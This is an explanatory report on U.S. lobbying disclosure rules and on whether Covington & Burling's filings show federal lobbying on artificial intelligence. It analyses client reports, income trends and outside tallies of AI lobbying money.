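# Covington & Burling's federal lobbying on artificial intelligence: what the disclosure filings show

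## What a law firm must disclose about its lobbying

Covington & Burling LLP is a law firm that advises companies on regulation, litigation and transactions. It also lobbies Congress and federal agencies for some clients. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires it to report this lobbying every quarter, with a separate report for each client. These reports are the main public evidence of whether anyone has paid the firm to lobby on artificial intelligence (AI).

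The Clerk of the House of Representatives and the Secretary of the Senate collect the reports and publish them online. Their joint *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) sets out how they interpret the law. The guidance has no legal force of its own, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcing the law.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is someone who works for a client for pay, makes more than one "lobbying contact" for that client, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. The percentage is a share of the time spent on that client, not of all the person's work, so a lawyer who works ten hours for a client in a quarter and spends two of them on lobbying activities meets the 20 percent threshold.

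A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a "covered official" on the client's behalf. In Congress, covered officials are the members and the staff who work for them, for committees or for the leadership. The executive-branch list is much narrower: the president and vice president, the Executive Office of the President, the top political ranks of the departments, generals and admirals, and the political appointees known as Schedule C employees. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not on it, so a conversation with the agency staff who draft a technical rule may not be a lobbying contact. "Lobbying activities" is a wider term that covers the contacts and the research and planning done for use in them.

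This test matters for a law firm because many people may share the work for one client. The Clerk gives the example of a firm with two lawyers on an account. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and speaks to officials. The other spends 25 percent of his time on it but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client, even if its lobbying income is above the threshold.

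A firm that has a lobbyist for a client must register if it receives, or expects to receive, more than $3,500 from that client for lobbying in a quarter. The threshold recently rose from $3,000, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), a post on Covington's own blog. The next inflation adjustment is due on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* page. Since $3,500 buys only a few hours of a partner's time at a large Washington firm, the threshold probably keeps little paid lobbying out of the filings, though the definition of a lobbyist could keep out more.

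### The registration and the quarterly report

The firm files a separate registration, Form LD-1, for each client within 45 days of being hired to make lobbying contacts or of making its second contact, whichever comes first. The LD-1 names the client, the people who will lobby and the issues they expect to lobby on. It also names any outside organization that pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and helps direct it, and any foreign entity that owns at least 20 percent of the client.

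After that comes a quarterly report, Form LD-2, due 20 days after the quarter ends: on April 20, July 20, October 20 and January 20, or the next business day. The duty lasts until the firm terminates the registration. In a quarter without lobbying the firm still files, and ticks a "no activity" box, so a client's presence on the list does not prove that anyone lobbied for it that quarter. (A further form, the LD-203, covers political contributions and has no place for issues.)

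On each LD-2, the firm reports a single good-faith estimate of everything it earned from the client for lobbying that quarter, including expenses it billed, rounded to the nearest $10,000. If the total is below $5,000, the firm ticks a box instead of giving a figure. Rounding makes little difference for a large account but can nearly double the figure for a small one. In the Clerk's example, $5,700 becomes $10,000.

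The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits lobbying disclosures for Congress every year. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), it checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports, none of them Covington's. GAO estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports and all their relevant issue codes for 87 percent. These results are reassuring about what filers report, but they don't cover unreported lobbying, which GAO's mandate does not require it to look for.

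### Where AI appears on the form

The firm fills in a page for each broad subject on which it lobbied and picks a three-letter general issue code for it. The Clerk of the House lists 79 codes, including ones for apparel and gambling, but none for AI.

A firm therefore has to report AI lobbying under whatever code it thinks fits. It might choose CPI (computer industry), SCI (science and technology), TEC (telecommunications), CPT (copyright, patent and trademark) for a dispute over training data, or DEF (defense) for military systems. The words "artificial intelligence" can appear only in the free text below the code, under "specific issues". A search by code will miss some AI lobbying and return a lot of lobbying unrelated to AI.

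How much a report reveals depends on how much detail the firm gives about the specific issues it lobbied on. *Page Two*, the Clerk of the House's instructions for this part of the form, says a firm should give a bill's number, its title and the sections that interest the client. A bill number alone is not enough, and neither is a restatement of the general issue code. A defense authorization act, for example, may contain a few AI provisions among hundreds of others, so a report that cites only the act doesn't show whether the firm lobbied on AI.

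A filing is an explicit AI filing if its text names artificial intelligence, an AI bill or an AI technology. A filing on a neighboring subject, such as export controls on chips, is at most AI-related, and a reader who counts it as AI lobbying is making an inference.

### What stays outside the filings

Much of a law firm's AI work does not appear on these forms. Legal advice is the largest category. Covington's lawyers obtain and manage patents "across a broad range of industries and technologies", according to the firm's *Patent Counseling and Prosecution*, and that work counts as lobbying only if it supports a contact with a covered official. The same applies when a client pays the firm only to follow AI bills. Under the guidance, the firm does not have to register until it makes contacts or expects to.

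The Act also exempts written comments that a firm files in a public proceeding, such as one on an agency's proposed AI rule. But the Clerk of the House treats an exempt communication as lobbying activity when it supports one that is not exempt. If Covington filed a comment and then argued the same point to a covered official, the lobbying income it reports could include fees for time spent on the comment.

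The Act does not cover lobbying of state governments or "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact lawmakers. These filings therefore do not include lobbying on an AI bill in the California legislature. Work for foreign governments and political parties generally falls under a different law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

The LD-2 has no line for the client's position, so an entry that names an AI bill is equally consistent with support, opposition or a request to change one clause.

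### One report, line by line

Covington's work for Intellectual Keystone Technology LLC, a Delaware company that owns patents, illustrates these disclosure requirements. The report in the table is the amendment that Covington & Burling (2026) filed for the second quarter of 2025.

| Part of the LD-2 | What belongs there | Covington's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Name and business | Intellectual Keystone Technology LLC; patents for display and solar power technology |
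| Period and type | Quarter, and whether the report is an amendment | April 1 to June 30, 2025; amendment, posted March 4, 2026 |
| Income | One rounded figure | $190,000 |
| Line 15 | General issue codes | CPI, CPT and TRD (trade) |
| Line 16 | Specific issues | Raising awareness of intellectual property, supply chain and policy issues in the display industry; same text under each code |
| Line 17 | Chambers and agencies contacted | Senate, House, Commerce Department, International Trade Administration, Defense Department, Office of the Secretary of Defense, Air Force |
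| Line 18 | Lobbyists | Stephen Rademaker, Christopher Adams, Sooan Choi, Stephanie Barna; covered positions blank |
| Line 19 | Interest of any foreign entity | Samsung Display, whose products go into goods exported to the United States, might benefit from greater awareness of the issues |

Line 16 mentions no bill, rule or agency decision, which is little detail by the Clerk's standard. Line 17 lists fewer separate agencies than it appears to, because the International Trade Administration is part of the Commerce Department and two of the other entries are parts of the Defense Department. Covington contacted those defense bodies without using the DEF code, so the agencies listed are a poor guide to the issue codes, and presumably vice versa.

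Line 19 is the part of the form that comes closest to showing what anyone wants. The guidance's model wording for it ends with a "specific desired outcome", and the outcome Covington gives is greater awareness. The line also shows who is behind an unfamiliar client. Covington & Burling's *Lobbying Registration* for this client, from February 2023, lists Samsung Display as holding 41.9 percent of the company and Samsung SDI as holding another 41 percent.

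A firm must disclose any "covered position," meaning a past job as a covered official, that a lobbyist held in the 20 years before first lobbying for the client. It does so only once per client, on the LD-1 or on the first LD-2 that adds the lobbyist, so a blank field on a later quarterly report doesn't show whether the person held one. The field is blank for all four lobbyists here, but three of them had held covered positions. The 2023 registration lists past government posts for Rademaker and Adams. Barna joined the account later, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Intellectual Keystone Technology LLC*, a record compiled from the filings, lists hers. Neither source lists any for Choi.

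When a firm marks a lobbyist as "new", a blank field should mean that the lobbyist had no covered position to disclose, because any such position must appear on that report. Covington & Burling (2025) left the field blank for James Smith, whom it added to the account and marked as new in its original report for the first quarter of 2025. He probably had nothing to disclose, but this is not certain, because GAO estimated that about 22 percent of quarterly reports may not have disclosed covered positions properly, with a margin of error of up to nine points.

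The report does not divide the $190,000 among computers, patents and trade. Congress.wiki's *Intellectual Keystone Technology LLC*, an outside summary of the filings, splits each filing's amount evenly across its issues, which would put about $63,000 on each code, but this is a convention that nothing in the filing supports. The first-quarter report lists the same three codes and the same sentence with $250,000, and nothing in the text explains the difference. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, wrote in a reply to Bach (2025), in *Income vs Expenses*, a thread on the group's data forum, that nobody can calculate an accurate dollar amount for any one issue because most reports list several and give no shares. If one of the three codes here had concerned AI, the report would show only that the client paid $190,000 for lobbying that included AI.

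Neither the registration nor the two 2025 reports mention AI or name a bill. The CPI (computer industry) code here applies to a client that holds display patents, so counting every CPI filing as AI lobbying would include it by mistake. Outside summaries can add to the confusion. Legis1, a political information service, describes the same client as pushing Congress for stronger patent protection, links it to three named patent bills and mentions tariffs on AI chips as context. The filings are worded vaguely enough to cover a conversation about AI, but they could also cover almost any other subject that touches the display industry.

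A firm must file an amendment immediately when it discovers an error or omission, or when either congressional office notifies it of a defect, according to the Clerk of the House's *Activity Report Amendments*. Under the U.S. Congress' *Lobbying Disclosure Electronic Filing* (2019) manual, the firm selects the same quarter again and either edits the old report or starts with an empty form. Either way, it submits a complete new version with its own income figure. Covington's amended figure of $190,000 therefore replaces whatever it first reported for the quarter, and adding the two would count that quarter twice.

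Congress.wiki appears to add the amendments to the original reports, since it lists three amendments beside the four quarterly reports and gives a total of about $1.1 million "across seven filings". One of the three amendments is for the first quarter, so even the $250,000 figure may be out of date. The LD-2 form has a box to mark an amendment but no line to explain it. To see what Covington corrected in March 2026, more than seven months after the report was due, a reader would have to compare the amendment with the original.

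## Clients, issues, bills and lobbyists in Covington's filings

Seven quarterly reports that Covington filed for five clients do not mention artificial intelligence, an AI bill or an AI technology. The reports are for quarters between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, inclusive. Outside summaries of Covington's work on two larger accounts, the chip designer Qualcomm and the drug industry's trade group, do not mention AI either. No filing by the firm that explicitly mentions AI has been found.

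These seven reports are weak evidence that Covington has filed none for an AI company, and a single such report would reverse the finding. Legis1 counted 33 active lobbying clients at the firm in August 2026. If Covington had that many throughout, it would have filed about 500 quarterly reports from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, and seven is less than 2 percent of that total. The seven are also not a random sample, and none covers 2023 or any quarter after June 2025.

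### What the seven reports list

| Client | Quarter and income | Codes and specific issues | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technology International | Q3 2024, $30,000; Q4 2024, $20,000 | DEF: other transaction authorities; S. 4638, S. 4882, S. 4942 | House, Senate | Xenakis, Barna | Neither explicit nor AI-related |
| Intellectual Keystone Technology | Q1 2025, $250,000; Q2 2025, $190,000 | CPI, CPT, TRD: awareness of display industry issues | House, Senate, Commerce, Defense and others | Rademaker, Adams, Choi, Barna; Smith in Q1 only | Neither |
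| Samsung Semiconductor | Q1 2025, $50,000 | TAX: domestic and international tax policy | House, Senate, Treasury | McClellan, Koo | Neither |
| RWE Alliance | Q1 2025, $30,000 | HCR (health), MED (medical research), SCI: real-world health data and analytics policy | Senate | Schreurs | AI-related at most |
| Sushma Raman, a private citizen | Q1 2025, no activity | None | None | None | Neither |

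Covington (2025) listed tax policy as the only issue for Samsung Semiconductor, and Congress.wiki also describes the account as mainly about tax. Anyone who sorts by the client's business would probably count this as AI lobbying because the company makes chips. But the wording could cover a tax credit for chip factories or almost anything else in the tax code, and a guess about which part the client cared about isn't enough to call the report AI-related.

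The RWE Alliance is harder to classify. Its members work with "real-world" health data, which comes from sources like medical records and insurance claims instead of clinical trials. Covington (2025) entered the same phrase, "Real-world health data and analytics policy", under all three codes. Analytics can include machine learning, and rules on health data affect what developers can use to train medical AI. But people analyzed health records statistically long before anyone called it AI. "AI-related at most" seems right, though a stricter reader could reasonably put the report under "neither".

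Covington (2025) filed a no-activity report for Raman, a client since 2018. The report lists no issue, lobbyist or income. If any of the 33 clients in the Legis1 count had reports like this, fewer than 500 reports have issue text to search.

### Advanced Technology International and the defense bill

Advanced Technology International (ATI) is a South Carolina nonprofit that builds research and development collaborations. Covington reported identical issue text for ATI in the third and fourth quarters of 2024 (Covington, 2024, 2025). The text begins with "Educational overviews and updates on Other Transaction Authorities" and then cites three Senate bills. Other transaction authorities let federal agencies sign research and prototype agreements outside the usual procurement rules, which is presumably why ATI would pay to inform Congress about them.

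The entry's only possible link to AI is S. 4638, one of the three bills. It was the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defense policy bill. It contained AI provisions, as these bills have for years, but Covington cited no sections, so the entry does not show which part interested ATI.

The rest of the text suggests that the lobbying concerned contracting. S. 4882 would have created a pilot program to track awards made through other transaction authority, the only subject mentioned in its title. S. 4942 was the year's spending bill for the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and health agencies also use other transaction agreements. The lobbying cost $50,000 over the two quarters.

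Calling the ATI reports AI-related would make the term too broad to be useful, because the rules for other transaction agreements also cover purchases that have nothing to do with AI. The Defense Department buys some AI prototypes through these agreements, so a change in the rules could affect companies that sell AI to the military. But the government also bought Covid-19 vaccines this way, and it would be odd to call the same reports vaccine lobbying.

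It also seems unlikely that Covington left AI out through inattention. The firm's lawyers were following AI bills closely that quarter. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* (2024), a round-up on another Covington blog, opens with AI and describes strong bipartisan interest in federal AI legislation. This is only weak evidence, because the lawyers who write the blog may not fill in the forms.

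### Qualcomm

Qualcomm is a far larger account. It paid Covington $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2024. *K Street isn't slowing down as clients look ahead to tax fights* (Oprysko, 2024), an issue of the POLITICO Influence newsletter, ranked that contract first among all lobbying contracts that quarter. A year later, Qualcomm paid $680,000, its lowest quarterly amount since at least 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms See Lobbying Business Largely Unscathed* (2025).

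The evidence on what Qualcomm paid Covington to lobby on is second-hand. Congress.wiki summarizes Covington's reports for the company as covering patents and other intellectual property, trade and export controls, and science and technology policy. It mentions the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, measures on patent eligibility, and controls on outbound investment, but not AI. This is weaker evidence that Covington didn't lobby on AI for Qualcomm than the same omission in a filing would be, because a short summary of many reports could easily leave out a phrase that appeared in one or two of them.

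If the summary is accurate, these subjects differ a good deal in how much they have to do with AI:

- **Patents.** The RESTORE Patent Rights Act would make it easier for a patent owner who wins an infringement case to get a court order against further use of the invention. It would apply to AI patents only because it would apply to all patents. Patent eligibility is a little closer, because it determines which software inventions anyone can patent.
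- **Export controls.** US controls on advanced chips aim largely at China's ability to train AI, so they affect AI directly. Qualcomm's main business is wireless chips, though, and the summary doesn't identify the controls.
- **Outbound investment.** This is the closest of the three. Federal restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology cover AI systems as well as semiconductors and quantum computing. A chip company could still be lobbying only about the semiconductor part.

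The account can be described as "AI-related" because it covers export controls and outbound investment. It would be explicitly about AI if even one report named AI, which can only be determined by reading the reports.

The AI-related category is imprecise but worth keeping, because a search for the words "artificial intelligence" can miss relevant lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) reports that the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck described its work for Nvidia as issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". Nvidia makes the chips that most large AI models run on, and Chinese buyers' access to those chips was one of the main AI policy fights of 2025. Covington's export control work for Qualcomm could also concern AI without being described that way, though nothing available shows that it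 does.

Qualcomm's own employees also lobby on AI and file separate reports. According to Congress.wiki, those reports cover policies for artificial intelligence and immersive technologies, connected and automated vehicles, and a tax credit for semiconductor design in H.R. 802, the STAR Act of 2025. The lobbyists listed there are not the ones at Covington. Most likely, Covington handles patents and trade while Qualcomm's staff handle AI, but the summaries of the two sets of reports may not cover the same quarters.

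### Clients with several lobbying teams

Qualcomm's split matters for every other large client because a company may employ its own lobbyists and also hire several firms. Each team files its own reports, so an AI entry in one report is evidence about the team that filed it.

The clearest case is SK Americas, a US company in the South Korean SK Group, which also includes the memory chip maker SK hynix. Oprysko's newsletter of April 23, 2024, lists Covington, Invariant and Squire Patton Boggs as new registrants for SK Americas. A report for SK Americas under the code SCI gives its specific issues as "Semiconductor-related policies and developments; Issues relating to artificial intelligence". Anyone who searched for the client's name and "artificial" would find this report and might mistake it for Covington's.

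The SK Americas report is almost certainly not a Covington filing. Its contact number is not the one Covington uses, and the record marks the client as filing for itself. A second SK Americas report on the U.S. Senate site also names AI and lists Paul DeLaney III as a lobbyist. DeLaney posted the company's own report in January 2025, in which SK Americas (2025) gave $1.36 million in lobbying expenses, whereas a hired firm would have reported income.

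It is still unclear whether Covington lobbied on AI for SK Americas. A Covington & Burling registration took effect on March 1, 2024, and the firm had 45 days to file it, until April 15, about a week before the newsletter came out. Those dates fit SK Americas, but they would fit any other client Covington took on that month. Among the firm's known clients, SK Americas has the filings most worth checking for AI, because it has told Congress in its own name that AI is one of its issues. Covington may just as well have taken the trade or tax work.

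The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade group for large drug companies, presents the same problem on a larger scale. It spent $9.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, and one of its outside law firms, Arnold & Porter, had a contract worth $410,000 that quarter, according to Oprysko. *Generative Influence* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, tallies AI lobbyists by client, using disclosures that mention artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, or data centers. A client's total in such a tally can include its own staff and people at any number of outside firms, so a high total doesn't show that a particular firm contributed to it.

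Covington was still lobbying for PhRMA in the first quarter of 2025, when the trade group paid it $420,000, according to Bloomberg Law, up from $190,000 in the same quarter of 2024, according to ProPublica. These figures don't show whether the account continued into 2026. Congress.wiki's summary says the account covers drug patents, approvals and other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policy, biosimilars (near-copies of biological drugs), rules on drugs for rare diseases, and pricing. The summary doesn't mention AI, but FDA policy could include the agency's approach to AI in drug development, and a summary might well omit that detail.

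If PhRMA's own staff or another of its firms reported lobbying on AI, that would not be evidence that Covington did so. The same applies to Qualcomm's in-house reports and the SK Americas reports.

### Legal work on AI

Covington does a lot of AI work unrelated to lobbying. Chambers, a directory that ranks lawyers, puts the firm in the second band of its national AI ranking and cites its work for ByteDance and TikTok. Covington drafted a template agreement for them to use when licensing generative AI models from other companies, and it negotiated with several providers of AI video models.

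This was clearly AI work, but none of it belongs on a lobbying report, because Covington dealt with private companies on the client's behalf and did not contact covered officials. The work is easy to misread because TikTok was also fighting one of the most visible lobbying battles in Washington. TikTok and ByteDance spent nearly $2.7 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, according to Oprysko's newsletter, when Congress was considering a bill to force the app's sale. Someone who knew that ByteDance lobbied heavily and that Covington advised it on AI could easily conclude, without support from either fact, that Covington lobbied for ByteDance on AI.

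Covington describes its AI practice in similar terms in its brochure. It has advised clients on AI in autonomous vehicles, conversational assistants, digital health products, financial services, personalized advertising and malware detection, among other uses. The same lawyers could lobby Congress on any of these subjects. If they did so for a client and met the Act's tests, a registration for that client should exist as evidence of the lobbying.

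### The lobbyists on the technology accounts

Eight Covington lobbyists appear repeatedly on the accounts most closely related to technology. The table lists their appearances in Covington's own reports separately from those in the outside summary of the Qualcomm account, because that summary is weaker evidence.

| Lobbyist | In the seven reports | In the Qualcomm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Barna | ATI; Intellectual Keystone Technology | Yes |
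| Stephen Rademaker | Intellectual Keystone Technology | Yes |
| Morgan Schreurs | RWE Alliance | Yes |
| Nicholas Xenakis | ATI | No |
| Holly Fechner | None | Yes |
| Matthew Shapanka | None | Yes |
| William Wichterman | None | Yes |
| Paul Ray | None | Yes |

Fechner has the most obvious connection to technology. She co-chairs the firm's Technology Industry Group, according to Covington (2025), which also announced that The Hill had named her, Wichterman and Rademaker to its list of top lobbyists. Her government experience is outside technology, as policy director to Senator Edward Kennedy and chief labor and pensions counsel to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions.

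Some of the others held earlier posts that fit their accounts more closely. Barna was general counsel of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defense authorization bill, and she is on the ATI account, which cites that bill. Xenakis, who is also on that account, was general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles patents among other subjects. Rademaker was an assistant secretary of state who worked on arms control, which is relevant to questions about exports and national security. The covered position fields for Barna, Xenakis, Rademaker and Schreurs are blank in the seven reports, as they usually are once a lobbyist has been on an account for a while.

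All this is evidence about what these people know and whom they know. A biography on the firm's website that listed AI as a specialty would be the same kind of evidence, since it wouldn't identify a client who paid for a contact with a covered official. The reports do identify clients, but they link lobbyists to AI only loosely, because Covington lists its lobbyists once for each general issue code and one code can cover several subjects. If a future report listed AI and patents together under CPT with five names below, a reader would know that all five had lobbied under that code but not which of them had talked to anyone about AI.

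## Reported income and what outside tallies add

Covington reported $6.52 million in federal lobbying income for 2025, a little over a third of what it reported for 2021. The 2025 total is less than half a percent of the firm's revenue, which Bloomberg Law puts at around $1.5 billion a year. The total covers every issue for every client, so it is the most Covington could have earned from AI lobbying that year, but it doesn't show how much of the money, if any, came from AI.

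### Income since 2017

To get a firm's annual total, a database adds up the income on the firm's quarterly reports, using only the latest version of any amended report. OpenSecrets, formerly the Center for Responsive Politics, cleans the Senate's records and standardizes the names of people and organizations, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying Methodology*. OpenSecrets researcher Dan Auble explained in reply to Bach that the group's tables put lobbying firms' income and other organizations' expenses in a single "amount" field. A separate field marks the reports that hired firms filed.

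Bloomberg Government and Legis1 add up the same reports and get nearly the same totals. For Ballard Partners, the top-earning lobbying firm of 2025, Sludge's *K Street's Trump Boom* (2026) gives just over $88.1 million, based on OpenSecrets data. Bloomberg Government gives $88.3 million and Legis1 $88.4 million. Legis1 attributes such gaps to later amendments and to different ways of grouping affiliated companies.

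The annual figures below come from Bloomberg Government's *2020 Top-Performing Lobbying Firms* (2021), *2021 Top Performing Lobbying Firms* (2022), *9th Annual Top-Performing Lobbying Firms Report* (2024) and *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026). OpenSecrets' own figures should be close.

| Year | Covington's reported income | Rank by income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $16.1 million | 17th of 306 firms |
| 2021 | $17.4 million | 19th |
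| 2023 | $9.7 million | 41st of 381 |
| 2024 | about $8.1 million | not available |
| 2025 | $6.52 million | 83rd of 360 |

The 2024 figure is calculated from the 19.33 percent drop that Bloomberg Government reported for 2025. The table has no total for 2022, but Covington took in just over $4 million in the second quarter of that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brownstein, Akin Gump, Holland & Knight Top Rivals in Lobby Cash* (2022). That was about its 2021 pace, so the steepest part of the fall came after mid-2022.

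Powerbase's *Covington & Burling LLP*, a wiki page that cites OpenSecrets, gives $13 million for 2017 "as of November". Third-quarter reports are due in October, so this is probably nine months of income, a pace of about $17 million a year. Treating it as a full-year total would overstate growth between 2017 and 2021, when there was probably little.

Legis1 gives the most recent figure, $1.55 million from 33 active clients in "this past quarter". Its page describes a registration filed on August 7 but gives no year. The quarter is most likely the second quarter of 2026, so the client count above is dated August 2026. However, the income would fit the second quarter of 2025 just as well. *Top 100 Lobbying Firms of 2025*, from LegiStorm, another company that compiles the filings, gives Covington $5.15 million for the first three quarters of 2025. Subtracting the $2.1 million that Bloomberg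 Law reported for the first quarter leaves an average of about $1.5 million for each of the next two.

LegiStorm counted only 21 Covington clients over those nine months. Legis1 may also be counting clients with open registrations but no activity, though neither company explains its count. If Covington had 21 clients throughout, it would have filed about 315 quarterly reports since the start of 2023 instead of 500, and the seven reports described earlier would still be about 2 percent of the total.

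Health care and pharmaceutical clients make up the largest part of the firm's lobbying business, according to Legis1, followed closely by technology, telecommunications, aerospace and defense. However, Qualcomm paid the firm more than any other client in early 2025.

### Why the income fell

The fall appears in both the annual reports and quarterly figures from several news outlets, and it is far too big for differences in counting to explain. Nobody seems to have published a full explanation, but the larger accounts help narrow down when and where the money went.

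Covington took in an unusually high $5.5 million in the first quarter of 2021, up from $4.0 million the quarter before, according to *Brownstein edges out Akin Gump in first quarter revenue* (Oprysko, Lippman and Mueller, 2021). More than half came from two clients, Qualcomm ($1.5 million) and the South Korean battery maker SK Innovation ($1.4 million).

Qualcomm paid Covington $1.4 million in the second quarter of 2022, according to *K Street's boom continues* (2022), and $1.2 million in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, Covington's quarterly lobbying total fell from just over $4 million to $2.2 million, so other clients must have accounted for most of the decline. In the following year, Qualcomm cut its payment by about $520,000 but the total barely changed, which means the other clients together paid more.

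Politics is the obvious explanation for the drop in Covington's lobbying income in 2025. On February 25, 2025, President Trump issued a directive against Covington lawyers who had advised Jack Smith, the former special counsel. Bloomberg Law found little effect on first-quarter lobbying income, but the directive came halfway through that quarter. Income then fell to about $1.5 million in each of the second and third quarters and roughly $1.4 million in the fourth. WilmerHale, another law firm that Trump targeted, lost 21 percent of its lobbying income in 2025, while lobbying firms' combined revenue rose 26 percent, according to Bloomberg Government.

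Both firms' lobbying income was already falling, however. Bloomberg Government's figures imply that it fell by about 17 percent at Covington and 13 percent at WilmerHale in 2024. About 85 percent of Covington's decline between 2021 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2024. Covington may well have lost lobbying clients because of the directive, but its decline began earlier.

### Dividing a single report

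None of these totals can be turned into a figure for AI, because a firm does not itemize its income by issue. Suppose that Covington reported $60,000 from a client for one quarter and listed four issues, one of them AI. There are two common ways to count it:

| Method | AI income from the report |
|---|---|
| Count the whole report | $60,000 |
| Divide evenly among the four issues | $15,000 |
| True amount | Unknown |

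The true amount could be a few hundred dollars, if AI came up in one phone call, or nearly the full $60,000. If the client filed four such reports in a year, the two methods would differ by $180,000 for that client. The even split also depends on what counts as an issue. If Covington had listed AI as one of three subjects under the same code, dividing that code's share among them would reduce AI's share to $5,000.

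The exception is a report that lists only one issue. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, could determine how much a steelmaker had paid the law firm Akin to lobby on the proposed merger of Nippon Steel and US Steel because Akin had disclosed no other lobbying for that client. A Covington report that listed only AI would likewise show how much the client had paid for AI lobbying.

Adding up many reports doesn't solve the problem. Counting whole reports can only overstate the income from AI in the reports it includes. An even split can overstate or understate it, and there is no way to check whether the errors cancel out. Auble also warned Bach about double counting. A company that files its own reports should include its payments to outside firms in its expenses, so adding the firms' reports to the company's counts those payments twice.

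### Bloomberg Government's AI totals

For its ranking of firms in 2025, Bloomberg Government searched the filings for a list of keywords and added up the full revenue on each report that matched. It left out reports that companies filed for themselves, which avoids double counting. It acknowledged that the revenue on a report covering several issues may not all relate to AI.

The keyword list is broad. Besides "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "large language model", it includes "autonomous vehicles", "robotics", "GPU", "big data", "internet of things", "augmented reality" and "smart glasses". A report on privacy rules for internet-connected thermostats could match even if it had nothing to do with AI, and the client's entire payment would then count.

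By this method, lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported a record $37.2 million for the fourth quarter, up 38 percent from a year earlier, and almost $130 million for the year, which is consistent with the sum of the other two figures.

Oprysko (2026), citing a Bloomberg Government analysis, reports in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from the same quarter of 2025. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which conflicts with the claim that $37.2 million in the fourth quarter was a record. It would also leave only about $53 million for the second and third quarters combined, or about $26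 million each, which would be an odd drop in a year when lobbying was booming.

Late and amended reports might account for a small part of the gap. A change of method, such as a longer keyword list or a broader definition of an AI client, seems more likely, though neither article mentions one. The two growth rates are similar, and each probably compares figures compiled the same way. The dollar amounts should not go on the same chart, because the apparent jump of more than 40 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026 may be partly an artifact.

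### Counting lobbyists instead of dollars

Public Citizen avoided the income problem by counting lobbyists. It searched House filings from 2020 through 2025 for AI, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". Anyone who reported lobbying on one of these subjects at least once in a year counted as an AI lobbyist for that year.

In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI issues, about 26 percent of the 13,699 federal lobbyists OpenSecrets counted. The share was 11 percent in 2022. About 90 percent of the 3,570 matched on "artificial intelligence" or a variant, so the broader terms made little difference to the result.

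AI's share of lobbying money is much smaller than its share of lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's $130 million is under 5 percent of the $2.84 billion that lobbying firms took in during 2025. Public Citizen also counts companies' own lobbyists, but the main reason for the gap is probably that it counts a person for the whole year if AI is mentioned in one quarter. Public Citizen points out that its AI lobbyists also work on many other issues.

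Keyword searches also miss relevant lobbying. Public Citizen gives the example of an entry for "energy infrastructure", which might well be about data centers but would not match. Bloomberg Government's list omits "data center", "semiconductor" and "export controls". Both searches would therefore miss Covington's work for Qualcomm on export controls unless the lobbying report also used one of their terms. They would also miss the health data entry for the RWE Alliance, which mentions "analytics" but no term on either list.

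Public Citizen found 30 AI lobbyists working for PhRMA in 2025, when Covington was one of the group's outside firms. Some of the 30 could work for Covington, but PhRMA itself submitted the filing that Public Citizen cites as evidence of the group's AI lobbying.

### How Covington compares with other firms

Bloomberg Government's article on the 2025 ranking discusses more than half a dozen firms with AI work, from Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck to one-person shops, but does not mention Covington. Oprysko's article on early 2026 does not mention it either. This shows only that Covington was not prominent enough to discuss, because the 2025 article names just a few firms and the full ranking is in an interactive table. Covington's place in that table, if it has one, is unknown.

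Covington's total lobbying income limits how high it could rank by AI-related revenue. Holland & Knight earned $2.43 million from AI-related reports in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. That is nearly half of what Covington earned from all its lobbying in the same period. Mehlman Consulting, which ranked first in early 2026, had more than $2.5 million in AI-related revenue in a single quarter, according to Oprysko. If the $1.55 million that Legis1 reported is typical of Covington's recent quarters, the firm would fall well short of Mehlman even with AI named in every report.

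A small lobbying practice can still do a lot of AI work. TwinLogic Strategies had about $2.5 million in lobbying revenue in 2025, much less than Covington, and more than 30 percent of its revenue came from clients in the AI business or with AI policy priorities. But TwinLogic specializes in technology, while Covington's lobbying practice covers several industries and lobbying is a sideline for many of its lobbyists. Bloomberg Government put Covington's revenue per lobbyist at $296,364, which implies that 22 people shared its 2025 lobbying income. Mehlman's revenue per lobbyist was about $1.2 million.

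*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent from a year earlier. That is more than Covington earned from all its lobbying clients in the whole of 2025. The comparison is only rough, because the companies' spending includes their own staff as well as outside firms.

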